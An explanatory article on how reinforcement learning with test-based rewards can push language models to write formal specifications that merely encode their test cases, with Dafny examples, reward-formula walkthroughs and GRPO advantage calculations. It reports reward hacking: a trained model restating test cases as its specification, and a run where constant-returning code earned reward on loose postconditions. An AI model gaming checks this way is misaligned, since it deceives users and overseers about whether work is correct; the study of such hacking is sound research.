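# Specifications that encode their test cases: how test-based rewards produce them and what limits them

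## Specifications, tests and rewards: the background

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a notation exact enough for a machine to check. Its precondition defines which inputs are valid, and its postcondition defines which outputs are correct for them. Language models now write specifications as well as code, and several research groups train models for specification writing by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from running each specification on a finite set of inputs and outputs. A model can then score well by writing a test-fitted specification, which gives the right verdicts on the known cases because it encodes them rather than stating the general property. The extreme case is a lookup-table specification, which lists only the known input-output pairs.

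### The largest element of an array

Take a method that receives an array of whole numbers and returns the largest. In Dafny, a programming language with its own syntax for specifications and a built-in verifier, the specification might look like this:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
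```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element exceeds the returned value m and that m is itself an element. It is easy to write the first `ensures` line and forget the second. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same method as the running example in *SpecRL*, a study of how to train models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. They point out that without the last line, an output of 100 for the array [3,1,4,1,5] would count as correct. Dafny also checks code that calls the method against the method's specification, not its body, so without that line a caller couldn't prove anything that depends on m being in the array.

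A proof of correctness shows that every run of the method that starts from a valid input ends with a correct output. Logicians write this as {Pre} P {Post}, a Hoare triple. The proof for the array method uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that m is an element of the part scanned so far and nothing in that part exceeds it. This holds at the start, when the method has scanned only the first element and set m to it. Each pass preserves it, because the method replaces m whenever it finds a larger element. When the loop ends, the method has scanned the whole array, so the postcondition follows. In Dafny, the programmer (or a model) writes the invariant. The verifier then turns the program, specification and invariant into logical formulas for an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data.

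Verus does the same for Rust code. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step of a proof. A proof in any of these tools covers every valid input, unlike a test suite, which covers only the inputs someone chose to run.

### Specifications that every program satisfies

A specification can be read as a single condition on an input x and an output y, and this is how Huang and colleagues treat it:

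Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

A specification states that if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds. This implication is false only when the precondition is true and the postcondition is false, so there are two trivial ways to make it true for every input-output pair. With `ensures true`, the postcondition holds whatever the output is. With `requires false`, no input is valid, so the program doesn't have to satisfy the postcondition on any input. A method that returns 0 for every array verifies against both, and so does any other method that terminates without error. Such specifications are vacuous, meaning that the proof succeeds but gives no information about the program.

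A specification can also be partly vacuous. In Huang and colleagues' version of the example, the method returns −1 for an empty array, but the specification requires a non-empty one. The implication is therefore true for any output on the empty array, and a caller learns nothing about a case that the code handles correctly.

Weak specifications create a further problem when a model is rewarded for passing a verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run in Dafny where some tasks had trivial or very loose postconditions. Implementations that returned a constant satisfied them, so the model earned the reward without writing the intended algorithm. In that run, the tasks supplied the specifications and the model wrote the code, but a model that writes the specification can create the loophole itself.

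### What a verifier cannot check

In an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), somebody asks for a sorting program, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The verifier correctly accepts the program, because the requirement that the output keep the input's items appears only in the English request, which the verifier does not receive. The paper's benchmark includes 182 pairs of an English description and a Dafny specification that deliberately disagree, and all 182 still verify. This shows that a verifier offers no protection against such mistakes, but it does not measure how often models make them, because the builders of the underlying collection required the specifications to verify.

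Even a better verifier could not determine whether a specification matches what the user intended. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats an informal request as standing for a set of intended input-output pairs. A specification is correct when it allows exactly those pairs, but no program can check this because only the user knows the intended set. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, had already distinguished checking code against a specification, which can be done mechanically, from checking a specification against the user's intent, which cannot. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, still names the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

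Someone who could never write the four lines of Dafny above can still say that 5 is the right answer for [3,1,4,1,5] and that 4 is not, and a trusted program, called a reference solution, can produce thousands of such answers. Researchers therefore check specifications by running them on concrete cases. The alternatives have drawbacks. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reference specification takes an expert's time for every problem, and that a language model acting as judge can miss subtle mistakes.

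### Early work on testing specifications

Checking specifications against tests began as a way to grade models rather than train them. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, gave GPT-4 and other models a plain English description of a function and asked for a postcondition, written as a Python or Java assertion. The models did not see the test inputs. A postcondition counted as correct if the output of a reference solution satisfied it on every test input. The condition `true` passes that check, so the researchers also measured how much a postcondition rules out. They sampled many solutions to the same problem from a language model, kept wrong ones that behaved differently from each other, and calculated the fraction that the postcondition caught on at least one test input. With GPT-4, they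 obtained correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems in a Python benchmark, and these caught up to 81% of the wrong programs on average. On large Java projects, model-written postconditions caught 64 historical bugs.

According to a caption in that paper, the model tended to return checks of single points, or code with side effects, instead of a general condition until Endres and colleagues worded their prompt to discourage this. No reward was involved, and the tendency to answer with examples existed before anyone trained a model on test scores.

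Running a postcondition as an assertion only works if a computer can evaluate it. Dafny's specification language allows more than that: a condition can range over all integers, for instance, and no program can try them all. Lahiri's proposal of 2024 was to test such specifications symbolically, which means fixing concrete values and asking the verifier for a proof. For a test with input i and output o, and a postcondition φ, the verifier tries to prove

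{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

A postcondition passes the correctness check if, for every test, the proof succeeds that it holds when x is the test input and y is the test output. This check doesn't use an implementation. The tool then alters each test's output up to five times, for example by dropping an element from an array or adding a random amount to a number, and reports the fraction of altered pairs for which the proof fails. The postcondition `true` passes the correctness check but scores 0 on this measure.

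The task in the worked example in Lahiri's paper is to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4 had written a postcondition saying that every element of the result occurs in both arrays and that no element occurs twice, and human reviewers had labelled it strong. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right result is [4,5]. But [4] and [5] each satisfy the postcondition too, because it doesn't require the result to contain every shared element. The postcondition scored 0.6. The fix is to require that a number is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

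In preliminary results, Lahiri could check 64 of 153 Dafny specifications, and for a large majority the scores agreed with the human labels. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the human work (one test gave the cube of 5 as 25). A failed proof does not show that a statement is false, since the solver may not have found the proof. Lahiri conjectures that failure is a strong sign of falsehood when the proof for the unaltered output succeeded. The solver can also fail to prove true statements. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, it has to consider every candidate divisor up to 96. Some later systems execute specifications instead. Agarwal and colleagues compile Verus specifications into Rust code, and *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each Lean postcondition with an executable version.

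### Acceptance tests and rejection tests

An acceptance test pairs a valid input with a correct output, and the specification should accept it. A rejection test is either an invalid input or a valid input paired with a wrong output, and the specification should reject it. Many papers call these positive and negative tests.

Huang and colleagues list four rejection tests for their array method. Three pair [3,1,4,1,5] with 14 (the sum), 100 (far too large) and 3 (an element, but not the largest). The fourth pairs the empty array with 99, where the method would return −1. A specification that requires only a non-empty array and an output no smaller than any element rejects only the pair with 3. A specification that drops the precondition and also requires the output to be an element of the array whenever the array is non-empty rejects three of the four. Acceptance tests could not have distinguished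 these two specifications, because both accept every output that the method really produces, as does `ensures true`.

Invalid inputs need separate handling. An invalid input makes the precondition false, which makes Pre ⇒ Post true, so the combined formula accepts the inputs that rejection tests are meant to catch. Agarwal and colleagues test the two parts separately, running the precondition on valid and invalid inputs and the postcondition on correct and wrong outputs for valid inputs. Their example is binary search, which requires a sorted array. A precondition that checks only the array's length fails because it accepts an unsorted array.

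### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers in this area usually describe a specification's faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they do not agree on which is which. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits everything the program can do, and complete if it admits nothing else. Wang and colleagues call a postcondition unsound if it accepts a wrong output, and incomplete if it rejects a correct one. The specification `ensures true` is therefore sound but incomplete under the first definition, and complete but unsound under the second. It is clearer to call a specification too strict if it rejects some correct outputs, and too loose if it accepts some wrong ones.

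| Fault | Example for [3,1,4,1,5] | Term in Huang and colleagues | Term in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | rejects 5 | unsound | incomplete |
| Too loose | accepts 100 | incomplete | unsound |

Lahiri uses the terms as Huang and colleagues do, and Agarwal and colleagues use them as Wang and colleagues do. In *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) follow Wang and colleagues for postconditions, but they call a precondition sound if it accepts every valid input, whereas Agarwal and colleagues call it sound if it accepts no invalid one. Ye and colleagues do this because they define soundness by the set of programs that satisfy the whole specification. A precondition that accepts more inputs requires a program to handle more cases, so fewer programs satisfy the specification. Anyone comparing "soundness" figures across papers therefore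 has to check each paper's definition.

### How a score trains a model

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate reference answers, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer the model produces. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a program scores each, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. A compiler, a verifier or a batch of test runs can supply the score. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies passing unit tests as the usual signal for code. It also warns that optimizing against the alternative, a second model trained to predict quality, drifts towards answers that score well without being correct. For specifications, one of the rewards in *Re:Form* (2025) depends on whether the Dafny verifier finds the specification consistent with the given code. `ensures true` meets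 that standard, which is a good reason to add rejection tests.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to turn scores into training steps; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper. It compares each answer with the others that the model gave to the same prompt. For G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

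Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose a model writes eight specifications for one problem, and one scores 1 while the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful specification gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.38. Training makes the successful one much more likely. If all eight had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. As the textbook notes, dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Wang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead.

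When the score comes from tests alone, two specifications with the same verdicts on those tests receive the same reward, even if one defines a largest element and the other lists the arrays in the test file. The tests are also few. Problems in the benchmark of Ye and colleagues have a median of 5 positive and 12 negative tests, and the programs on which Huang and colleagues train have about 12 rejection tests each, while the array method alone has infinitely many possible inputs. Agarwal and colleagues treat a pass as evidence that a specification is faithful, provided the tests cover the relevant boundary cases. This is reasonable when grading a model that has never been exposed to the tests, but it is less clear what a score on finitely many cases establishes when training has pushed the model towards whatever raises that score.

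## The forms a test-fitted specification takes

Wang and colleagues report that one of the models they trained came to restate the given test cases as its specification. Such a restatement can take several forms, which all give the same verdicts on the known tests but differ on other inputs. Those differences determine which checks can catch each form.

Suppose the known acceptance tests for the array method are [3,1,4,1,5] with output 5, [9,2] with 9, and [7] with 7. The known rejection tests are [3,1,4,1,5] with 4, [9,2] with 2, [7] with 8, and the empty array, which is the only invalid input. A fresh test uses a valid input that is not in the known tests, such as [2,8,6], for which 8 is correct and 6 is wrong. In the formulas, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are the known acceptance tests and X is the set of their inputs.

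### Open, closed and default tables

An open table fixes the output for each tested input and puts no condition on the others:

∀i (x = xᵢ ⇒ y = yᵢ)

In Dafny, where `a[..]` stands for the contents of the array, this is

```
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] ==> m == 5
  ensures a[..] == [9,2] ==> m == 9
  ensures a[..] == [7] ==> m == 7
```

For [2,8,6], the left side of every implication is false, so every implication is true. The postcondition accepts 8, 6 and any other number.

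A closed table requires the input and output together to be one of the known pairs:

∃i (x = xᵢ ∧ y = yᵢ)

```
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures (a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] && m == 5)
       || (a[..] == [9,2] && m == 9)
       || (a[..] == [7] && m == 7)
```

No output for [2,8,6] satisfies this, so it rejects 8 along with 6.

A default table adds one fixed answer d for all untested inputs:

∀i (x = xᵢ ⇒ y = yᵢ) ∧ (x ∉ X ⇒ y = d)

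```
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures m == (if a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] then 5
                else if a[..] == [9,2] then 9
                else if a[..] == [7] then 7
                else 0)
```

For [2,8,6], the specification accepts only the default, 0, although the largest element is 8. How often the default is right depends on the task. Few arrays have 0 as their largest element, but if a method checks whether a number is prime, a default of `false` is right for 75 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

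In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), a postcondition is precise on a set of inputs if, for those inputs, it accepts the intended outputs and no others. Open, closed and default tables are all precise on X. The paper's method looks for loose postconditions by searching for a spurious output at each test input, but none of the three tables accepts a spurious output at those inputs.

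Lahiri's 2024 measure has the same limit, because it alters the tests' outputs but keeps their inputs. An open table accepts every original pair and rejects every altered one, so it gets a perfect score of 1, well above the score of GPT-4's more general postcondition for shared elements. Lahiri assumed that the model could not see the tests and so could not copy them.

### Narrowed preconditions

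A specification can also avoid untested inputs by declaring them invalid. The extreme version replaces the precondition with

Pre′(x) = (x ∈ X)

and can then use a postcondition that happens to work on those few inputs:

```
  requires a[..] in {[3,1,4,1,5], [9,2], [7]}
  ensures m in a[..] && m >= 5
```

The postcondition requires the result to be an element of the array that is at least 5. This is a wrong description of the largest element, because it accepts both 8 and 6 for [2,8,6] and accepts nothing for [1,2]. But each of the three admitted arrays has exactly one element that is at least 5, and that element is the largest.

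If a checker evaluates Pre ⇒ Post as one formula, this specification is equivalent to the open table. It accepts any output for inputs outside X and only the known answer for inputs in X.

By contrast, when a checker runs the precondition separately, as Agarwal and colleagues' does, a single fresh acceptance test exposes the narrowed precondition, which rejects the valid input [2,8,6]. Dafny also refuses calls to the method on [2,8,6] under the narrowed precondition, whereas the open table allows them but lets the calling code prove nothing about the result.

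A milder version leaves out one awkward input x\*:

Pre′(x) = Pre(x) ∧ x ≠ x\*

For instance, `requires a.Length >= 1 && a[..] != [9,2]` lets the postcondition "m is the last element" pass the acceptance tests if the checker uses the combined formula, because the postcondition is correct for the other two arrays. With separate checks, the exclusion counts against the specification because [9,2] is a known valid input. Excluding a valid input can still help if the tests wrongly list it as invalid.

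Wang and colleagues found such cases when they used prompted models to build their dataset. Of 3,276 candidate specifications, 8 failed only because the precondition accepted an input that the tests listed as invalid. These 8 came from 5 problems, and in 4 of the 5 the input was actually valid. The automatic repair step narrowed the precondition to reject the input in all 5, so in those 4 it made the specifications agree with the tests but less accurate. Such cases were rare, and no reinforcement learning was involved.

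Some preconditions are narrow for reasons other than fitting to tests. *BRIDGE* (2025), a study of program synthesis in which models reason about specifications in several styles, warns that excessive input guards can make a specification too narrow.

### Near-tables

A near-table combines a general clause G, which is wrong or too weak, with exceptions for some of the tested inputs. If E is the set of inputs with exceptions, the postcondition is

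∀xᵢ ∈ E (x = xᵢ ⇒ y = yᵢ) ∧ (x ∉ E ⇒ G(x, y))

The open, closed and default tables are the extreme cases in which E is all of X and G is `true`, `false` or y = d. A near-table has a G that depends on the input in some way that resembles the task. For example, the last element happens to be the largest in two of the three tested arrays, so one exception is enough:

```
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures m == (if a[..] == [9,2] then 9
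                else a[a.Length-1])
```

This passes all the known tests, but for [2,8,6] it accepts 6 and rejects 8. The general clause can also be true but too weak:

```
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures a[..] == [7] ==> m == 7
```

Without its last line, this specification would accept 8 for [7] and fail a known rejection test. The last line corrects only that case, so the specification still accepts 100 for [2,8,6]. It rejects 6 for the same list because it rejects any output smaller than one of the elements. A tester therefore needs a wrong output that is too large to expose this specification, whereas any wrong output for [2,8,6] exposes the open table.

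Weak general clauses are also common in specifications that nobody has fitted to tests. In one task that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the numbers in each pair had to have no common factor greater than 1, but the specification by gpt5.3-codex required only that they not both be even, so it accepted (3,6). This is an ordinary mistake, but if (3,6) were a known rejection test and the model added an exception for that pair, the specification would become a near-table and would still accept (3,9).

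Another example comes from a baseline model that Huang and colleagues rewarded for writing specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. For a method that searches a list for a named item, the model wrote a postcondition that required the method to report a match if the first item matched, but didn't require it to do so if a later item matched. The postcondition rejected 5 of 8 wrong outputs. The reward used no test cases, so a clause that covers too few inputs is not by itself evidence of test-fitting.

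An exception can also be hard to see. Suppose the task is to square a number and the known test inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The formula n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3) correctly gives 1, 4 and 9 for these inputs, then gives 22 instead of 16 for n = 4. It contains no list of cases, but the extra term is zero exactly at the tested inputs.

### How the forms fare against tests and proofs

The table applies when the known tests are right, each tested input has one correct output, and the checker runs the precondition separately. Each fresh rejection test pairs a valid, untested input with a wrong output. The last column shows whether a correct program satisfies the specification, which is what a proof would have to establish.

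| Form | Known tests | Fresh acceptance tests | Fresh rejection tests | Proof against a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open table | passes | passes all | fails all | succeeds |
| Closed table | passes | fails all | passes all | fails |
| Default table | passes | fails unless the default is correct | passes unless the wrong output is the default | fails unless the default is correct for every untested input |
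| Precondition admitting only tested inputs | passes | fails all | depends on the postcondition | succeeds |
| Near-table, clause too weak | passes | passes all | fails some | succeeds |
| Near-table, wrong clause as in the last-element example | passes | fails some | fails some | fails |

The results for the open and closed tables follow from a short argument. Let T(x, y) mean that y is a correct output for the valid input x. Then, for every valid x and every y,

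Closed(x, y) ⇒ T(x, y) ⇒ Open(x, y)

The left implication holds because the closed table accepts only the known pairs, which are all correct. The right implication holds because the open table accepts every correct pair (x, y). If x is a tested input xᵢ, then y must be yᵢ, the only correct output, so the row for xᵢ holds. If x is not a tested input, no row applies, so the table accepts the pair.

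No number of acceptance tests can expose an open table, because each test is a pair for which T is true, and the open table accepts every such pair. A proof against a correct program P can't expose it either, since P satisfies T(x, P(x)) for every valid x and therefore Open(x, P(x)) as well. Testing a wrong output for a tested input also fails, because the table lists the right output and rejects the wrong one. Only a wrong output for an untested input can expose the table, and one is enough because the table accepts all of them.

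The closed table has the opposite fault: it rejects even correct outputs for inputs it doesn't list. It also rejects every wrong output, so no rejection test can expose it, but any acceptance test on a new input does. Trying to prove that a program meets the specification also exposes it, because no program can return an acceptable output for an unlisted input such as [2,8,6]. That proof can succeed for a default table, which allows an output for every input, because a program that looks up the same table satisfies it.

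*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks that an open table would pass. A model is given a Dafny program with its tests and asked for the missing specification and proof annotations. The verifier must prove the program correct, and it must also prove each test assertion from the specification alone, without using the program's body. The second check catches weak postconditions. In the paper's example, the postcondition of a binary search constrains the returned index only when it lies inside the array. The verifier then cannot prove that the search returns −1 for a missing element, because −7 would also satisfy the postcondition. An open table passes both checks because its rows are true of the program and it has a row for each assertion. The researchers also tell the model not to insert unproved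 assumptions, switch off termination checks or delete test assertions, but an open table needs none of these.

The same kind of assertion would expose an open table if it used a fresh input. To prove that the result for [2,8,6] is 8, the verifier has to rule out every other output, and an open table rules out none of them. One assertion therefore replaces a separate rejection test for each wrong output at that input. Lahiri considered this kind of check but decided against it, partly because it gives no credit to a strong but imperfect specification and partly because it fails correct specifications that allow several outputs.

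The argument for the open table also fails for tasks with several correct outputs. In Lahiri's example of shared elements, both [4,5] and [5,4] are correct. If a row requires [4,5], the proof fails for a correct program that returns [5,4]. A row can avoid this by listing all the correct outputs. Wang and colleagues kept only contest problems with a single accepted answer when they collected training data, so the argument applies to those problems.

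Wrong tests can also favor an incorrect specification over a correct one. In the dataset where one test gave the cube of 5 as 25, a specification that defines cubes correctly fails that test, but a near-table with the exception `n == 5 ==> r == 25` passes it. Only a proof against a correct program, or a correct test for 5, would reveal the problem.

### Specifications that resemble test-fitted ones

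A vacuous postcondition is an open table with no rows. The table's formula then reduces to `true`, just as a precondition that admits only tested inputs reduces to `requires false` when no inputs were tested. But `ensures true` fails every known rejection test that pairs a valid input with a wrong output, while an open table with rows for the tested inputs passes them all. That table also excludes programs that get a tested input wrong. A vacuous specification is therefore easier to detect with the existing tests than a filled open table.

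A postcondition that restates an algorithm has a different fault. It might define a recursive function and require the result to equal it:

```
function MaxOf(s: seq<int>): int
  requires |s| >= 1
{
  if |s| == 1 then s[0]
  else if s[0] >= MaxOf(s[1..]) then s[0]
  else MaxOf(s[1..])
}
```

The specification `ensures m == MaxOf(a[..])` is correct for every non-empty array and passes every correctly labelled test, known or new. The objection is that it computes the answer instead of stating what makes an answer correct, so the same mistake in reasoning can end up in both the specification and the program. Wang and colleagues call such postconditions tautological. They differ from test-fitted specifications because the definition of `MaxOf` could stay the same if the known tests were replaced with others for the same task, whereas the rows of a table would have to change.

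Some finite tables are complete specifications. For example, a method that takes two bits and returns the larger has only four possible inputs, so a table with four rows covers them all. When X contains every valid input, the open and closed tables accept the same pairs, and by the implications above both are equivalent to T. However, the limit on valid inputs must come from the task. If a model narrows the precondition to four arrays, the table is complete only because the model has changed the task.

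A finite domain can also be very large. In one of Wang and colleagues' example problems, the input is a list of up to 100,000 numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, so the number of valid inputs has more than 47,000 digits.

### Hard cases

Sometimes the problem statement prescribes a table. If a parcel service has five delivery zones and the request gives the price for each, the right specification is a table with five rows. Wang and colleagues instruct the LLM judge to object to a table that solves the problem unless the statement prescribes it. They also exempt problems whose natural description is a transformation of the input, which they identify by a majority vote of three model calls.

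A specification can be test-fitted even if every row in it appears in the statement. If the price list has five zones and the tests cover three, a specification with only those three rows is test-fitted. If the tests cover all five, a table copied from the tests is identical to one copied from the statement, and both are correct. A prescribed table can also be part of a general rule. For example, a word game might assign a value to each of the 26 letters. A specification that adds up these values covers every word, while one that lists the scores of three words covers only those three.

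A single special case can also be legitimate. In Huang and colleagues' version of the array method, the program returns −1 for an empty array, and their complete specification has a clause for that input. The clause is legitimate, even though it looks like an exception in a near-table, because the program treats the empty array separately and the remaining clauses are correct for all other arrays without further exceptions.

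The boundary is least clear when examples are the only precise part of a request. Lahiri counts input-output tests as formal specifications, at the most partial end of a spectrum. If somebody asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, the result for [1,2,3,2,4] could be [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4]. A test that expects [1,3,4] settles which is meant, and an open table with that row accurately records what the user has confirmed. The table becomes misleading when someone reads it as describing what should happen to other lists. A model can instead use the example to find the general rule that the result contains exactly the elements that occur once. *BRIDGE* recommends using tests this way, as a source of candidate constraints rather than a replacement for formal semantics.

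## How a test score becomes a reward for listing cases

A test-fitted specification becomes more common during training only if it scores at least as well as general specifications. Whether it does depends on how the reward combines test results with other checks, such as compilation and proof. Two reward formulas published in 2026 are simple enough to work through by hand.

### A reward that adds up stages

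Huang and colleagues give the model a Dafny program without its specification and ask it to add the specification and the proof annotations. The reward is a sum of four parts:

r = 0.05·E + 0.15·C + 0.30·V + 0.50·(rejection tests that the specification rejects ÷ all rejection tests)

E is 1 if a script can extract Dafny code from the answer, C is 1 if the code compiles, and V is 1 if the verifier proves that the program satisfies the specification. Each is otherwise 0. Scoring stops at the first failure, so the tests count only after a successful proof. This kind of rule is called a verification gate. Huang and colleagues took the weights from the design of *Re:Form*.

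Two more rules set the whole reward to zero, one when the model changes the program or inserts an unproved assumption, and the other when it writes a vacuous clause such as `ensures true`. Without the second rule, `ensures true` would get 0.50 because it always verifies, while a serious specification that compiles but fails verification gets 0.20. Huang and colleagues feared that the model would then settle on vacuous clauses and need many updates to stop writing them.

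That rule stops only the most blatant cases. The array method never returns anything below −1, so `ensures m >= -1` is true of the program, and it isn't vacuous because it excludes −2. But this postcondition rejects none of the four wrong outputs in the paper's example, and it would still score 0.50.

### The array example in numbers

The four rejection tests for the array method use only two inputs, [3,1,4,1,5] and the empty array. The weak specification, which requires a non-empty array and an output no smaller than any element, rejects one of the four, so its reward is 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. The stronger one, which also requires the output to be an element, rejects three and gets 0.875. The full correct specification, which adds that the result for an empty array is −1, rejects all four and gets 1.0.

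An open table needs one row for each of the two inputs:

```
  ensures a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] ==> m == 5
  ensures a[..] == [] ==> m == -1
```

The first row rejects 14, 100 and 3, and the second rejects 99. Both rows are true of the program. The model still has to supply a loop invariant from which Dafny can derive the first row. But if the proof succeeds, the model gets a reward of 1.0, the same as for the full correct specification.

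The model could also build its list of cases one clause at a time. Adding the first row to the weak specification raises the number of rejected tests from one to three, which raises the reward from 0.625 to 0.875. Adding the general requirement that m is an element of the array has the same effect.

Now suppose that the model writes four answers for this program (Huang and colleagues sample eight). The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.31, which gives these advantages under GRPO:

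| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Full correct specification, but the proof fails | 0.20 | −1.55 |
| Weak specification | 0.625 | −0.16 |
| Stronger specification | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| Open table | 1.0 | 1.06 |

Training on this group makes the table more likely and the correct specification less likely, perhaps only because the model left out an invariant. If a fifth answer contained the correct specification with a successful proof, both it and the table would have an advantage of about 0.86.

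The open table here is an illustration derived from the formula, and Huang and colleagues don't report one. Their model receives only the stripped program, not the tests, so it would have to guess which arrays the tests contain or pick up hints from repeated scoring. But neither the formula nor the proof distinguishes the table from the general property, so the main protection against open tables in this setup is that the model can't read the tests.

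### A reward set by the first failure

Wang and colleagues train models to write Lean specifications from a problem description, the limits on its inputs and a set of test cases. Each answer goes through a series of checks. Its reward is the value assigned to the first check it fails, or 1 if it passes them all, though a few extra rules override this.

| Outcome for a specification | Reward |
|---|---|
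| Wrong format or no code | 0 |
| Does not compile | 0.1 |
| Fails a test | 0.2 |
| Changes the given test cases | 0.1 |
| Tautological (computes the answer) | 0.1 |
| Fails the LLM judges' check of overall quality | 0.4 |
| Passes, but is enumerative | 0.4 |
| Special-cases the test inputs or copies the test cases | 0 |
| Passes everything | 1 |

An enumerative specification states the correct condition over a list of candidates, such as all sublists, that it builds from the input. The list does not depend on the test cases, and Wang and colleagues treat such specifications as partial progress.

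A tautological specification gets a lower reward than one that fails a test, even though it has passed every test. Wang and colleagues chose this reward by replaying the attempts from their training runs with different values. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, 8 don't compile, 5 fail a test and 3 are tautological. If a tautological specification gets 0.1, the group's mean is 0.13 and the three are below it. If it gets 0.3, the mean is 0.17 and they are above it, so training would make them more common. In the replay, 0.3 gave tautological specifications a positive advantage in groups where no attempt got the full score, while 0.1 kept their mean advantage negative in every group.

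The zero for special-casing works the same way. No outcome in the reward table has a lower value, so detected special-casing can have a positive advantage only if penalties for overlong answers pull the group's mean below zero. The rule also covers preconditions that exclude a test value. The rule applied to 0.17% of the 27-billion-parameter model's specification attempts and 0.08% of the 9-billion-parameter model's. These figures include only what the checks caught, so they don't show how often the models tried.

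Other rules protect the tests. The model must write the test cases into its answer as `#guard` commands, which make Lean report an error when an expression is false. The model could write `#guard true`, which tests nothing, so a guard counts only if it calls one of the model's own definitions. The model could also alter an expected output to match a wrong specification, so an answer that changes the test cases gets 0.1.

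Since a single failed test limits the reward to 0.2, a model can't earn more reward row by row as it can under the formula of Huang and colleagues. The incentive to list cases arises when a specification is nearly correct. If it fails one of twelve tests, adding an exception for that case can get it past the test stage, and the reward rises from 0.2 to 1 if the later checks miss the exception. Those checks matter a lot. The model that came to restate its test cases did so in a run where Wang and colleagues had removed the LLM judges, so passing the tests was enough for the top reward.

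### Comparing with a reference specification

The reward in *Re:Form* uses no test cases. It has a part for compiling, a part for verifying, and a "subset reward" for a specification at least as strong as a reference specification, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the same program. The Dafny verifier has to prove two implications:

Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_new

Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_new ⇒ Post_ref)

The first check requires the new precondition to allow every input that the reference allows. The second requires the new postcondition to reject, on those inputs, every output that the reference rejects. In the paper's example, a program subtracts 1 from k a total of n times. The reference requires n > 0 and k > n, and guarantees only that the result is not negative. A generated specification requires n ≥ 0 and k ≥ 0, and guarantees that the result is k − n. It passes the first check because its precondition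 is weaker, and the second because k − n is positive whenever k > n.

An open table for the array method fails the second check against any reference that describes the largest element, because the table accepts 100 for [2,8,6]. A precondition that admits only the tested inputs fails the first check. A closed table passes the second check but fails verification. Adding rows to a specification that is too weak doesn't help either, because the missing condition is still missing for every input not listed in the rows.

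This reward cannot distinguish between specifications once the implications hold. Huang and colleagues show this with the method that searches a list for a named item. The reference specification requires a reported match to be real, but doesn't require the method to report a match when there is one. It rejects 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The baseline model's specification, which covers only a match in first place, rejects 5, and the complete condition, which their own model found, rejects all 8. Under the test-based formula, these three specifications get 0.625, about 0.81 and 1.0. When a comparison replaces the tests, all three get 1.0, so the advantages no longer push the model from the reference towards the complete condition.

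Comparing a specification with a reference therefore helps guard against tables of test cases that would pass the tests, but it can't push a model much beyond a poor reference. It also needs a reference for every training program, which *Re:Form* acknowledges as a limitation. Tests are appealing largely because they are easier to produce and can still distinguish between specifications that a weak reference treats alike.

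### What makes listing likely

Even a reward that doesn't distinguish a table from a property leads to tables only if the model writes some. That depends mostly on whether the model can read the tests. In the setup of Wang and colleagues, the prompt contains all the tests, including the rejection tests, and the model must repeat them as guards. Since it already has to write out every input-output pair, it only needs to copy the same pairs into the postcondition to produce a table.

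Tests are worth showing because a problem description can be ambiguous. On Ye and colleagues' benchmark, adding test cases to the prompt raised the share of problems that frontier models solved within four attempts by 5 to 24 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from models fitting the specification to the cases.

The size of a table depends on the number of different inputs, which is smaller than the number of tests. Wang and colleagues use nine test cases per problem: three valid inputs with correct outputs, three invalid inputs, and three wrong outputs. In both problems the paper prints in full, the wrong outputs belong to the same three valid inputs, so a postcondition with three rows passes every test. Huang and colleagues ask for five inputs with three wrong outputs each, and five rows would be enough to reject all fifteen. Adding wrong outputs for an input already in the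 tests doesn't make a table harder to write.

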